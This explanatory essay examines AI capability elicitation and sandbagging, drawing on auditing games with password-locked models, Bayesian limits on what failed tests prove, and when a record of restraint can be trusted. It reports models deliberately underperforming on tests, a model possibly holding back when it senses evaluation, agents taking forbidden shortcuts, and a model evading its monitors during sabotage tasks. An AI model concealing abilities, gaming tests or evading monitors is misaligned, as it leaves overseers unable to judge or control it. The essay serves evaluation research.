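Training worked far better, and one correct demonstration of a test was enough to bring out Cedar's full performance on it. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking puzzles, but Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Only 13 points had been hidden, as measured with Oak's password. The training therefore also brought out or taught something the red team hadn't hidden, so testers can't treat the size of a gain as the amount of sandbagging.

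Harmless models improved as well, which caused false alarms. One demonstration raised Baobab's score by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Almost every model became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), because the opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves.

False alarms matter less to testers who only want to know what a model can do, because they can use the higher score whether the model was hiding the skill or just needed an example. But they matter a great deal to anyone claiming that a model *held back* on a test, since a model that had been doing its best could show the same improvement. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training to remove sandbagging, but are much less confident in using it to detect sandbagging.

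Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests cut refusals almost to zero but worsened performance on most tests. *The Elicitation Game* and another earlier study had recovered hidden ability this way. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier work often trained on requests much closer to the test, an approach that is more likely to succeed but may also improve harmless models.

The game is too small to yield a miss rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. Training on the right task recovered the hidden ability in both sandbaggers, but if the true miss rate were *m*, the chance of two successes in a row would be (1 − *m*)². That chance is still 5% when *m* is 78%, so two successes can't rule out a very high miss rate. For the eleven successes of Le and colleagues, the same calculation gives a miss rate of 24%. To bring that figure below 5%, testers would need successes in 59 independent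 cases without a miss. Eleven models that one team locked with one recipe are closer to one case than to eleven independent ones.

### When training should remove underperformance

Since counting can't settle the matter yet, testers need some reason to expect that training will work on a model nobody has tampered with. The usual argument has three steps:

1. If the model would underperform on the test, it also underperforms during training.
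2. The training signal penalizes underperformance.
3. The penalty removes the underperformance.

If all three are true, the model's score after training should be close to what it can really do. The argument is about what a model might do by itself, not what a skilled human user could get out of it. A few examples should also be enough to make a model stop holding back, because that is a much simpler change than learning to program. Cedar's recovery after a single demonstration fits this.

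A model may underperform on the test but not in training. Suppose testers have ten tasks, one of which is to conspire secretly with another AI system, and they randomly choose five for training and five for the test. If the model sandbags only on the conspiracy task, there is a one in two chance that training will leave out that task and so fail to address the sandbagging. Oak behaved like this. Training it on reasoning questions raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score, whereas training Cedar on science questions raised its hacking score by 17 points.

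Greenblatt and colleagues had more encouraging results. Training a locked model on one subject usually restored its performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. But in those experiments the model was also underperforming on the training subject. Training on a subject they hadn't locked was not very effective at restoring performance in the locked ones, which agrees with what happened to Oak.

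Training and test can also differ in who wrote the text the model continues. Demonstrations are usually someone else's writing, and a model may be able to tell that text from its own. It could then learn to continue an expert's work well but still underperform when it has to write the whole answer itself.

The training signal may also fail to penalize underperformance because the people providing it don't know what good performance looks like. If the best demonstration a human can write is worse than what the model could do, a model that imitates it perfectly is still underperforming. A grader who can't tell a brilliant plan from a mediocre one will reward both. People can compensate to some extent by taking more time, such as a week to judge what an agent did in five minutes. But more time may not help if the model has a skill that people lack. For example, a model might recognize the author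 of an anonymous account from the writing style and use this to work out whether a situation is real, which a human demonstrator would probably never think to try.

Human demonstrations can make a model worse. On RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. An agent that learned to work like a human might give up a strategy that suits it better.

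Finally, the penalty may exist without removing the problem. Four demonstrations may be too few. If a model underperforms on one task in a thousand, correcting this barely changes its average score, so training puts little pressure on the model to improve there. Some abilities may not come from training on the task at all. For example, a model that learned to keep learning over a few days of work might also do so over a month, and testers who can't train it for a whole month would have no direct way to elicit that ability. Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can strengthen only the behavior a model tries. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration Hacking* that some models can be made to resist elicitation that uses reinforcement learning.

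The argument requires all three steps to be true, so small doubts about each step combine into a larger doubt about the conclusion. If a tester is 90% sure of the first, 90% sure of the second given the first, and 90% sure of the third given the other two, they can be only about 73% sure that all three are true.

It is strongest for tasks like writing a program that passes a set of checks, where good demonstrations exist and a computer can mark the result. It is weakest for deceiving thousands of people over several months, where nobody can supply the demonstrations or reliably mark the attempts. Testers also can't build a good replica for that kind of strategy.

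### Would real concealment be easier or harder to overcome?

Concealment that researchers plant in a model is in some ways easier to undo than concealment that would arise by itself. A password lock follows a simple rule, while a real model might hide an ability for reasons that depend on its situation in complicated ways. The lock is also added late, to a finished model. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead locked small models from the start of training, using a toy task, unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked after training. The hidden skill may also be unusually easy to recover, because the researchers often trained the model in it just before hiding it.

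*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise reports that prompting and further training easily bring out what earlier test models were hiding, and describes a model built to withstand both. A low miss rate on the earlier models may therefore have more to do with how poorly they hid things than with how well elicitation works.

Other differences make planted concealment harder to detect than real concealment. AISI's red team was trying to win, and it trained Cedar directly to underperform, so Cedar never had to decide when or how to do it. A real model might have to work that out during the test, and its written reasoning could reveal what it was doing. In an earlier trial game, the red team trained a model to imitate another model that had been instructed to underperform. The trained model sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes, and the blue team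 caught it by reading its answers.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids some of the artificiality by using Chinese models that were already censored, so the researchers didn't have to plant the concealment. This is a valuable check, but getting a model to state a fact it withholds is different from getting it to carry out a forty-step attack.

None of these experiments can cover abilities that nobody has yet found a way to reveal, because researchers must already know how to bring out an ability to confirm that it is there. Those are the abilities that worry the sceptic. The experiments also leave out ordinary misses caused by bad tools, such as the harness faults that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC Prize's puzzle games. Password locks don't imitate such faults, and more demonstrations wouldn't have fixed them.

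A miss rate from password-locked models is probably too low for capable models in general, because it covers only one simple kind of hiding and no tool failures. The rate from AISI's adversarial game is probably too high for a model that doesn't know it is being tested and can't plan a deception. Nobody has good evidence about how large either error is.

### Why similar methods miss the same thing

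Testers naturally hope to reduce the miss rate by trying several methods. If two methods each miss 20% of hidden abilities and their failures have nothing to do with each other, both will miss only 4%. In general, though, the second figure has to be the miss rate in cases where the first method has already failed:

chance that both miss = miss rate of A × miss rate of B when A has missed

If the same obstacle defeats both methods, the last term is close to 1 and the second method adds almost no evidence. All sixteen of the blue team's extra system prompts relied on some wording changing Cedar's behaviour. The red team had trained Cedar to ignore everything but the password, so a seventeenth prompt would have been very weak evidence.

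Le and colleagues' results show how several elicitation attempts can fail for the same reason. They fitted their steering method to a password-locked model using school science questions, and it also recovered hidden knowledge about dangerous biology. But when they fitted it to a model that was underperforming because of its instructions and then applied it to a password-locked one, it recovered about 0%. A tester who had studied the wrong kind of concealment could therefore fail on biology, chemistry and hacking for the same reason each time. Several more elaborate versions of the method also failed on their circuit-broken model, recovering at most 2%. All of them made one fixed change to the model's internal signals, and the circuit-breaking undid it.

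Elicitation methods that seem alike can give very different results. Writing the start of the answer and giving five worked examples are both ways of prompting, yet the basic circuit-broken model scored 60.8% with one and 26.8% with the other. It is more useful to compare methods by the conditions they need to work. Fine-tuning needs demonstrations as good as the hidden skill, adding noise works only if the concealment is more fragile than the skill, and better tools help only if the model is trying. Testers get more from combining methods that need different conditions than from adding another version of one they have already tried.

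Testers can check whether elicitation methods miss the same models by recording which planted models each method misses. Suppose two methods each fail on 4 of 20 models. If they fail on the same four, the combined miss rate, meaning the share of models that both methods miss, is still 20%. If they fail on different ones, it is zero in that sample. Testers need this combined rate to turn a failure of both methods into a probability with Bayes' rule, because multiplying the separate rates would make a shared blind spot look like strong evidence that the ability is absent.

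## Giving the remaining ability a probability

A failed elicitation makes it less likely that a model has an ability, just as a negative result from a good test makes illness less likely without proving that the patient is well. Testers, like doctors, can estimate roughly how much less likely. The sceptic overlooks this evidence by treating an ability that testers haven't ruled out as one they know nothing about. Barnett and Thiergart may be right that tests put no firm upper bound on what a model can do, but testers can still conclude that it very probably lacks a certain ability.

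To do this they need the miss rate and a prior, which is the probability they gave the ability before the test. Suppose the prior is 30% and the miss rate is 20%, and imagine 1,000 models like this one. The ability is present in 300 of them, and elicitation misses 60 of those. The other 700 lack the ability, so elicitation fails on all of them. That makes 760 failures, and in 60 of them (7.9%) the model has the ability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

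P(able, after one failure) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.079

The more the two methods have in common, the less a second failure lowers the probability of ability. If the second method also misses 20% of able models, independently of the first, it will miss 12 of the remaining 60, and the probability will fall to 12/712, or about 1.7%. If it fails for the same reasons as the first, it will miss all 60, and the probability will stay at 7.9%. If it catches half of the 60, the probability will fall to 30/730, or about 4.1%.

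The probability never reaches zero, so the sceptic is right that no run of failures refutes the claim that the system has the ability. But most people would act differently on a probability of 1.7% than on one of 30%.

Testers can also estimate how likely an elicitation gap of a given size is. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, rank dangers on a single scale and assume that tests detect them at some rate *r* per step. If *r* is the same everywhere, the chance that the tests fall short of the model's true level by at least *d* steps is e^(−*rd*). The chance of being at least one step too low is about 5% when *r* is 3 and 61% when *r* is 0.5. The estimate can't be too high, because a model can't pass a test beyond its true level. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that accurate numbers for the formula will usually be hard to get, since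 testers would have to know how sensitive their tests are at levels of danger they may never have seen.

### When absence of evidence counts

The sceptic's position resembles the slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined that slogan in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), with fossils as one of his main examples. If finding a fossil of an intermediate form would support the view that two species share an ancestor, then failing to find one must count against it, at least a little. How much depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is.

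Fossils are rare, so suppose a search would find an intermediate form 5% of the time if the species shared an ancestor, and never if they didn't. A search that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which barely changes the probability of shared ancestry. For elicitation, the likelihood ratio of a failure equals the miss rate, because a model without the ability always fails. With a miss rate of 95%, a failure would lower the probability of ability only from 30% to 28.9%. The slogan is therefore roughly right for weak elicitation but not for strong elicitation, where a failure lowers the probability much more.

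Sober also gives the example of a fisher whose net has large holes, who can't learn from a catch without small fish whether the lake contains any. Similarly, a test that stops every agent after 10 million tokens can't show whether an agent could complete an attack that takes 30 million.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer disputes that absence counts only when finding something was likely. Brewer argues that scientists who study the distant past regularly appeal to missing evidence, even though they seldom expect to find any, and thinks they are justified because it gives them a starting point for investigating the other assumptions connected with the hypothesis. Elicitation sometimes works like this too, as when GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the puzzle games led OpenAI's staff to the faulty harness. This gives evaluators a reason to investigate a failure, but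 it doesn't help them estimate how likely the ability is once the investigation is over.

### The explanation that failures never remove

The calculation so far has assumed that an able model will respond to elicitation unless testers are unlucky or clumsy. A model might instead have the ability and hold back under every test they give it. Suppose that before any testing there is a 60% chance that the model is incapable, a 30% chance that it is able and responsive to elicitation (with the same miss rate of 20%), and a 10% chance that it is able but concealing. Here is what independent failures do to those probabilities:

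| | Before testing | After one failure | After two | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incapable | 60% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| Able and responsive | 30% | 7.9% | 1.7% | Almost 0% |
| Able but concealing | 10% | 13.2% | 14.0% | 14.3% |

Failures rule out only the responsive models. An incapable model and a concealing one are both certain to fail, so a failure can't favour either explanation over the other. The odds between them were 6 to 1 before testing and stay at 6 to 1 however many times the model fails. The probability of concealment rises slightly, because the probability lost by the responsive explanation is divided between the other two.

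Failed elicitation lowered the total probability that the model has the ability from 40% to about 14%, but failures can't lower it further. This limit is the exact form of the sceptic's argument, and it is narrower than the original claim that failed elicitation teaches testers nothing about whether the model has the ability.

The table also shows why a second method may add little. The first method misses 40% of able models, counting both kinds together. Most of those it misses are concealing their ability, so the second method misses 70% of the models that remain, and the third misses 91% of those still left. After ten failures, testers who assumed a steady miss rate of 40% would put the chance of ability at less than one in ten thousand, when it would actually be one in seven.

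Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses information theory to reach the same limit. If a model detects that it is being tested and follows a single policy for how to behave in tests, every result depends on that policy. Kaur points out that all the tests together then can't provide more information about the model than the policy lets through. If the policy is to fail, a thousand tests provide about as much information as one.

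### Evidence that would shift the odds

To change the 6:1 odds, testers need evidence that an incapable model is more likely to produce than a concealing one, or vice versa. They can look for it in several places, mostly outside the test the model failed.

A strategy usually requires other skills. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes an indirect way to argue that a model can't manipulate people, by showing that it lacks situational awareness, strategic planning or the ability to model what others believe. The paper notes that tests of dangerous abilities assume the model is doing its best, and a concealing model could fail the tests of these skills too. But a skill that ordinary work requires is harder to hide. Suppose a model regularly loses track of who knows what when it handles customers' correspondence, and that half of incapable models would do this but only a tenth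 of concealing ones, because hiding the skill would make their everyday work worse. The likelihood ratio is 5, which raises the odds that the model is incapable rather than concealing from 6:1 to 30:1.

Ordinary work can also shift the odds toward concealment. If customers report that the model keeps finding serious security flaws in their own networks, and such reports are six times as likely with a concealing model as with an incapable one, odds of 6:1 in favor of incapacity become 1:1. Testers would then have to take concealment as seriously as incapacity, however many times the model had failed their break-in test.

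Concealment takes skill because the model has to recognize tests and underperform in all of them without being detected. A 10% prior on concealment would be far too high for AutoGLM 9B, which often couldn't tell what mattered on a phone screen. Concealment is more plausible for GPT-6 Astra, which could underperform without its monitors noticing when testers told it to. A model that fails to do this on request is less likely to be doing it unasked, although a careful concealer might fail on purpose. Success therefore raises the probability of concealment more reliably than failure lowers it.

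A new kind of method may reveal an ability that every earlier test missed. In AISI's auditing game, prompting never brought out what Cedar could do, but one demonstration did. Suppose the odds are 6:1 that a model lacks the ability rather than hides it. If a new method would expose half of the models that have concealed an ability so far, its failure raises those odds to 12:1. Testers can estimate the fraction it would expose only by trying it on planted models that resisted every other method. That is a better use of their time than an eleventh attempt with an old method.

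### What a spotless record is worth

People usually praise an agent's restraint based on its record, but the value of that record as evidence depends heavily on how sure we are that the agent could have used the extreme strategy.

Compare two hypotheses about an agent. Either it is disposed to hold back, and will never use the strategy, or it is unrestrained, and will use the strategy at a rate *u* per occasion if it is able to. Let *p* be the probability that it is able, and let *N* be the number of occasions. An agent disposed to hold back is certain to have a spotless record. An unrestrained agent can have one for two reasons. It may be unable, with probability 1 − *p*, or it may be able and just not have used the strategy yet, with probability *p*(1 − *u*)^*N*. The likelihood ratio in favour of the disposition to hold back is therefore

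1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *u*)^*N*]

As the occasions mount up, (1 − *u*)^*N* shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 1/(1 − *p*), which it can never exceed. The numbers below assume that an unrestrained able agent would use the strategy on one occasion in ten:

| Probability of ability | 10 occasions | 50 occasions | 1,000 occasions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
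| 90% | 2.4 | 9.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.8 | 66 | 100 | 100 |

If the probability *p* that the agent has the ability is 50%, a record of clean runs can at most double the odds that it is disposed to hold back, and fifty runs are enough to nearly double them. Testing whether the agent can carry out the strategy would then strengthen the case more than collecting further clean runs. If a demonstration raised *p* to 99%, the same thousand clean runs would multiply the odds by about 100 instead of about 2.

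Even this somewhat overstates what the record shows, because restraint requires ability as well as the disposition to hold back. Suppose that half of 100 agents are able, and that half of the able and half of the unable are disposed to hold back. An endless record rules out the 25 that are able and not disposed to hold back. Of the 75 left, 25 are showing restraint and 50 are incapable. The record has raised the probability of restraint from 25% to 33%, but lowered the probability of ability from 50% to 33%. If 99% of the agents were able, the same record would raise the probability of restraint to 98%.

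The rate *u* also matters, and it depends on how much the agent had to gain. In the office tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, ten models used a forbidden shortcut in about 18% of runs when the official route was blocked and in 2% when it was open. If these rates are rough stand-ins for *u* and ability is 99% likely, ten occasions without a violation favor restraint by a factor of about 6.8 with the route blocked and 1.2 with it open. The rates average over well-behaved and badly behaved models, so an unrestrained agent would probably have higher ones.

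All this is an illustration, and real agents will violate the formula's assumptions. It assumes that ability and disposition are unrelated, that ability is all or nothing and doesn't change, that *u* is the same on every occasion, and that an agent disposed to hold back always does. It also makes two assumptions that affect the limit itself.

One assumption is that an incapable agent leaves no trace. If reviewers can see failed attempts, they will eventually see an unrestrained agent that lacks the skill try, and the limit disappears. Suppose such an agent would visibly try on one occasion in ten. Fifty occasions without an attempt would then favor restraint by a factor of about 194. But this would be evidence only that the agent is disposed to hold back, and the probability that it has the ability would still be 50%.

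The formula also assumes that an unrestrained agent never behaves well just because it thinks someone is watching. If one in ten able, unrestrained agents always suspects a test and behaves well as a result, the limit at *p* = 99% falls from 100 to about 9. For a capable model whose outputs often mention that it may be in a test, suspicion could easily matter more than any remaining doubt about its ability.

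### Bounds from counting clean trials

Statisticians have a way to handle a run of failures without any prior at all. If an event has probability *r* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately

*r* = 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, testers who see no success in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 3/*n*. Fifty failed break-ins put the success rate below about 6%, and it takes 299 to put it below 1%. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

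The rule explains why small tests miss rare successes. An agent that gets into a server once in 200 attempts on average would fail all fifty attempts in a trial 78% of the time, even without sandbagging or bad tools.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi develop this into a full procedure in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). Testers choose a threshold in advance, such as a 1% success rate, run their trials, and check whether the successes are few enough to conclude that the true rate is below the threshold. The test allows for some successes, but a tester who sees one needs 473 trials to reach the same conclusion as 299 trials with none, by the same arithmetic.

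They also propose checking the results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. When the ability is absent, this saves up to 40% of the trials on average. Testing several abilities requires more trials for each, because every test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. Their simplest correction divides the 5% risk of error among the tests, so testing ten abilities takes 528 clean trials per ability, compared with 299 for a single ability tested alone. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent abilities were based on too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

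More trials aren't always the best remedy. Kaur divides the probability of a clean result from a dangerous model by the probability of one from an acceptable model. With 520 prompts, and harm rates of 0.1% for the dangerous model and 0.05% for the acceptable one, the ratio is 0.77, so a clean result barely helps distinguish them. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure gives a ratio of 0.11. Matching that ratio would take a clean result on about 4,400 prompts. A procedure that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model doesn't help tell them apart, despite its high success rate.

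Kaur also finds a case where a test with no harmful outputs is stronger evidence than a test with one. If the dangerous model's harm rate is 1% and the alternative is 0.5%, the dangerous model should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. Seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate, and seeing none is stronger evidence for it. This is consistent with the rule that one success proves ability, because the question here is how often the model produces harmful output, not whether it can.

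Each of these bounds applies to only one protocol, meaning one way of prompting, equipping and sampling the model. A model that is concealing an ability has a true success rate of zero under a protocol it recognizes. Three thousand failures would correctly put that rate below 0.1%, but they wouldn't show what the model could do. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's faulty harness would have kept its scores down however many games it played.

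Testers can't assume that results from one protocol hold for others. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove that random samples from a single source of tasks support conclusions about that source, regardless of the model's internals. But the number of samples needed to estimate performance on *m* unrelated sources grows in proportion to *m*, so testers can do little better than test each one separately. They can save effort only where the sources overlap. Wu and colleagues also show that when an ability means getting every case right, as in arithmetic, all of a model's errors can fall in cases that nobody checks. Conversely, if a model succeeds only after a password, all its successes lie in one small set of unchecked cases.

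Use after release is also a new protocol, and a far larger one. *PosteriorBench* (2026) warns that people will call a released model more often, and with more varied inputs, than testers did, so behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a success are compatible with a success rate just under 0.1%, which would produce nearly a thousand successes in a million uses. *PosteriorBench* studies how to search for such behaviour by building a second model that displays it more often. None of the earlier training methods it tried did better than collecting real examples and training on those, which is of little help to testers who haven't seen any.

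### The limits of very long testing

Engineers had this argument about aircraft computers decades ago. The usual requirement for a critical system was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that this isn't absurd, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They asked how anyone could know that a system met the requirement.

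Suppose software has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and the observer started with no opinion about its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini derive the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing:

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run cleanly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running cleanly for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion clean hours, testers would first have to observe a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years. If we count runs instead of hours, GPT-5.5, which did 168 runs of the office tasks without taking a shortcut, would have an even chance of doing another 168 without one and a one in four chance of doing another 504.

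Strong prior beliefs can close the gap between the hours tested and the hours claimed, but the conclusion then rests mainly on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests for a thousand hours without failure can give even odds to a million failure-free hours only if they more or less believed this before testing. They expected objections to how they had represented ignorance, but argued that no such objection could remove a gap of several orders of magnitude.

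They also could not get around the problem by adding different kinds of evidence. One popular approach was to have separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. The versions did fail together less often than copies would have, but much more often than if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, and other versions are more likely to fail on it too. Elicitation methods probably also tend to fail together, since some abilities are harder to bring out than others whatever the method.

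Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their message still held, but corrected readers who had taken it for a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect, and faster computers had made much longer tests possible. But once a test is long enough, doubts about the test itself, such as whether the equipment works properly, matter more. Littlewood and Strigini now wanted engineers to give those doubts a probability too.

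Suppose 3,000 runs without an attack put an AI agent's attack rate below 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the agent recognized the tests and behaved differently because of it. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini suggested handling such doubts cautiously, by treating the system as certain to fail if the assumption in doubt is false. The probability of an attack on the next occasion could then be as high as 5.1%, nearly all of it from the doubt about the tests. Ten times as many such runs would lower it only to about 5.0%, so testers would do better to spend the money on finding out whether the agent can recognize their tests.

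Aircraft software could not react to being tested, so its designers' problem was too few hours of testing. A model that concealed its ability would also make the results of those hours unreliable.

### Are the priors invented?

Someone had to choose the 30%, the 60% and the 10% in these examples, and a critic can fairly ask what the arithmetic adds to a guess. Part of the answer is that good evidence makes the starting guess matter less. Here are four people with different priors, watching independent failures with a miss rate of 20%:

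| Prior probability of ability | After one failure | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 7.9% | 1.7% | 0.07% |
| 60% | 23.1% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 64.3% | 26.5% | 1.4% |

The two estimates began 80 percentage points apart, and after four failures they differ by less than two. Testers can therefore run the calculation for every prior that a reasonable person might hold and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, they need better evidence, which they wouldn't have learned by arguing about whether the claim is testable.

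Priors can also come from experience. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who began with no opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose a testing team has declared eight models incapable of something, and nobody has since got any of them to do it. The formula then gives a 90% probability that the team's ninth such verdict is correct. This assumes that the ninth model is similar to the other eight, which is a poor assumption if it is newer and better at recognizing tests. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anybody could measure similarity for software.

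Experienced testers can be badly wrong about such probabilities, as AISI's blue team was before it could train the models. Before relying on a tester's prior, a reader needs a record of how accurate the tester's earlier priors were.

Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect refuse to assign probabilities to design faults, which they consider a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. They would rather improve working practices. Littlewood and Strigini answer that people who disagree about which practices give more assurance are already disagreeing about how likely an accident is. Similarly, a company that releases a model after failing to elicit an ability is acting as if the probability that the model has that ability is low enough, given the harm a mistake could do, even if no one has written that probability down.

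The critic does have a strong case about concealment. When a model may be concealing an ability, another failure has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds of incapacity over concealment. Somebody who starts with odds of 6:1 and somebody who starts with 1:1 will still be that far apart after any number of failures. Testers can publish their miss rate, explain how they measured it, and let readers supply their own priors. This is good practice for ordinary misses, but it won't change readers' odds on concealment.

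## What each mistake costs

Two people who agree on every probability can still be right to act differently if one has more to lose by being wrong. Suppose a company's coding agent has worked for a year next to a badly protected payroll server and has never broken in. The company has to decide how far to trust the agent, and it could conclude that the agent held back when it lacked the ability to break in, or the reverse.

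The company might think the agent held back when it actually lacked the ability. The managers believe safety training kept the agent from breaking into servers, so they stop requiring a person to approve its commands. But the agent never had the skill to break in, and the training never taught it to leave other people's servers alone. Nothing goes wrong until the company replaces it with an agent that has had the same training but is much better at hacking. The managers trust the new agent because of the old one's record, and they have already removed the approvals that might have stopped a break-in.

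The managers might instead mistake restraint for inability, and conclude that the agent can't hack and that its training achieves nothing. Because the training also makes the agent refuse some harmless requests, they leave it out of the next model, which can then hack and hasn't been trained to hold back. Or they keep the training but put off repairing the payroll server, because they think the agent can't hack it. If a user then jailbreaks the agent, or gives it a task that it can finish only by going through that server, it might hack the server.

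A model that underperforms on tests makes this second kind of misreading more likely, and one recent model may be an example. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at its top risk level for hacking but one level lower for biology and chemistry. Some of the model's biology scores were slightly worse than those of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, yet an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks the best explanation is that the model sensed a test and was less inclined to do well. This is an interpretation of published results, and the scores may disagree simply because the tests differed. Thezvi also doubts that the model belongs at the top level for biology. But if thezvi's explanation is right, anyone who relies on the low scores is treating unwillingness as inability.

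### When to rely on restraint

Let *q* be the probability that the agent's good behaviour reflects restraint. Let C1 be the cost of wrongly assuming restraint, and C2 the cost of wrongly denying it. A company that relies on restraint loses C1 with probability 1 − *q*. A company that refuses to rely on it loses C2 with probability *q*. Relying on restraint is cheaper on average when

(1 − *q*) × C1 < *q* × C2

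which rearranges to

*q* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

This follows the rule of choosing the action with the greater expected value, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey calls the Bayes criterion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey points out that a choice between two actions doesn't require a figure for every outcome. The company only has to judge how many times worse it would be to trust an unrestrained agent than to keep unnecessary approvals. It doesn't have to estimate what a break-in would cost in money.

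If trusting an unrestrained agent would be 99 times worse than distrusting a restrained one, the company should rely on restraint only when it is more than 99% likely. Suppose that before looking at the record, the managers thought the agent equally likely to be disposed to hold back or not. The record then has to multiply those odds by 99. A clean record can multiply them by at most 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the agent has the ability, so *p* must be at least about 99%. If *p* is 99% and an able, unrestrained agent would break in on one occasion in ten, it would take 88 clean occasions to reach a factor of 99.

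The requirement changes quickly with the ratio of the costs. These figures all assume even odds before anyone looks at the record:

| C1 to C2 | Restraint must be more likely than | Record must multiply the odds by | Minimum probability of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | More than 1 | None |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 3 | 67% |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 9 | 89% |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 99 | 99% |
| 999 to 1 | 99.9% | 999 | 99.9% |

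The figures in the last column are slightly too low because they concern only the disposition to hold back, and restraint also requires the ability. For restraint to be 99% likely, the ability would have to be about 99.5% certain. The starting odds also matter. In the 99-to-1 case, managers who begin with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the disposition need a factor of only about 25 and about 96% certainty of ability, while those who begin with 1 to 4 need a factor of 396.

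When the stakes are high, the company must also rule out almost every other explanation of good behaviour. In the 99-to-1 case, if even one in ten able, unrestrained agents always suspects a test, no number of clean runs would be enough. The company would also need evidence that the agent didn't suspect it was being tested.

Many decisions require much less certainty. Suppose a phone agent could make purchases of up to $5 without asking, and an unwanted purchase would bother its owner three times as much as a needless request for permission. Restraint would then have to be at least 75% likely to justify letting the agent buy without asking. If nobody has tested the agent and there is a 50% chance that it can buy things, a record without unwanted purchases can at most double the odds of restraint, which isn't enough to reach 75%. But a tester could spend an afternoon telling it to buy things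 on copies of real shopping screens. If it nearly always succeeds, the tester might put the probability that it can buy things at 99%. A dozen occasions without an unwanted purchase would then raise the probability of restraint to about 77%, assuming that an unrestrained agent would make an unwanted purchase one time in ten.

### The worse mistake depends on the decision

Suppose the company with the payroll server puts the probability of restraint at 40%. If wrongly assuming restraint is 99 times as bad as wrongly denying it, that probability is far too low to justify removing the approvals.

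The balance of harms is reversed when the company decides whether to keep the safety training. Keeping training that doesn't work wastes some money and annoys some users. Dropping training that does work could produce a skilled model with nothing to hold it back. Suppose the second mistake is 19 times worse than the first. The company should then keep the training if the probability that it works is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, so at 40% it should keep it.

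The decision to repair the server depends mostly on whether the agent is able to break in. An unneeded repair takes a few days' work, while a break-in could expose everyone's salary and bank details, so even a small chance that the agent could get in justifies the repair.

The company should therefore keep the approvals, keep the training and repair the server. It can rely on restraint in one decision and not in another without contradicting itself, because it uses the same 40% both times and only the consequences of a mistake differ. A rule of never crediting restraint would have led the company to discard training that had a 40% chance of working.

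A company can also lower its threshold by limiting the damage an unrestrained agent could do. If monitoring would stop nine out of ten attacks, C1 falls from 99 to 9.9, and the threshold falls from 99% to about 91%. This works only if the monitoring catches the agents the company is worried about. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks, so a company shouldn't assume that monitors that catch clumsy agents will also catch skilled ones.

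The result also depends on whose losses are counted. The developer bears most of the delay and inconvenience of distrusting an agent, but strangers may suffer most of the harm from a break-in. If 9 of the 99 units of harm would fall on the developer and it ignored the rest, it would set its threshold at 90%. Even with correct arithmetic, it could then take risks that the strangers would not have accepted.

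### Should testers give a verdict or a probability?

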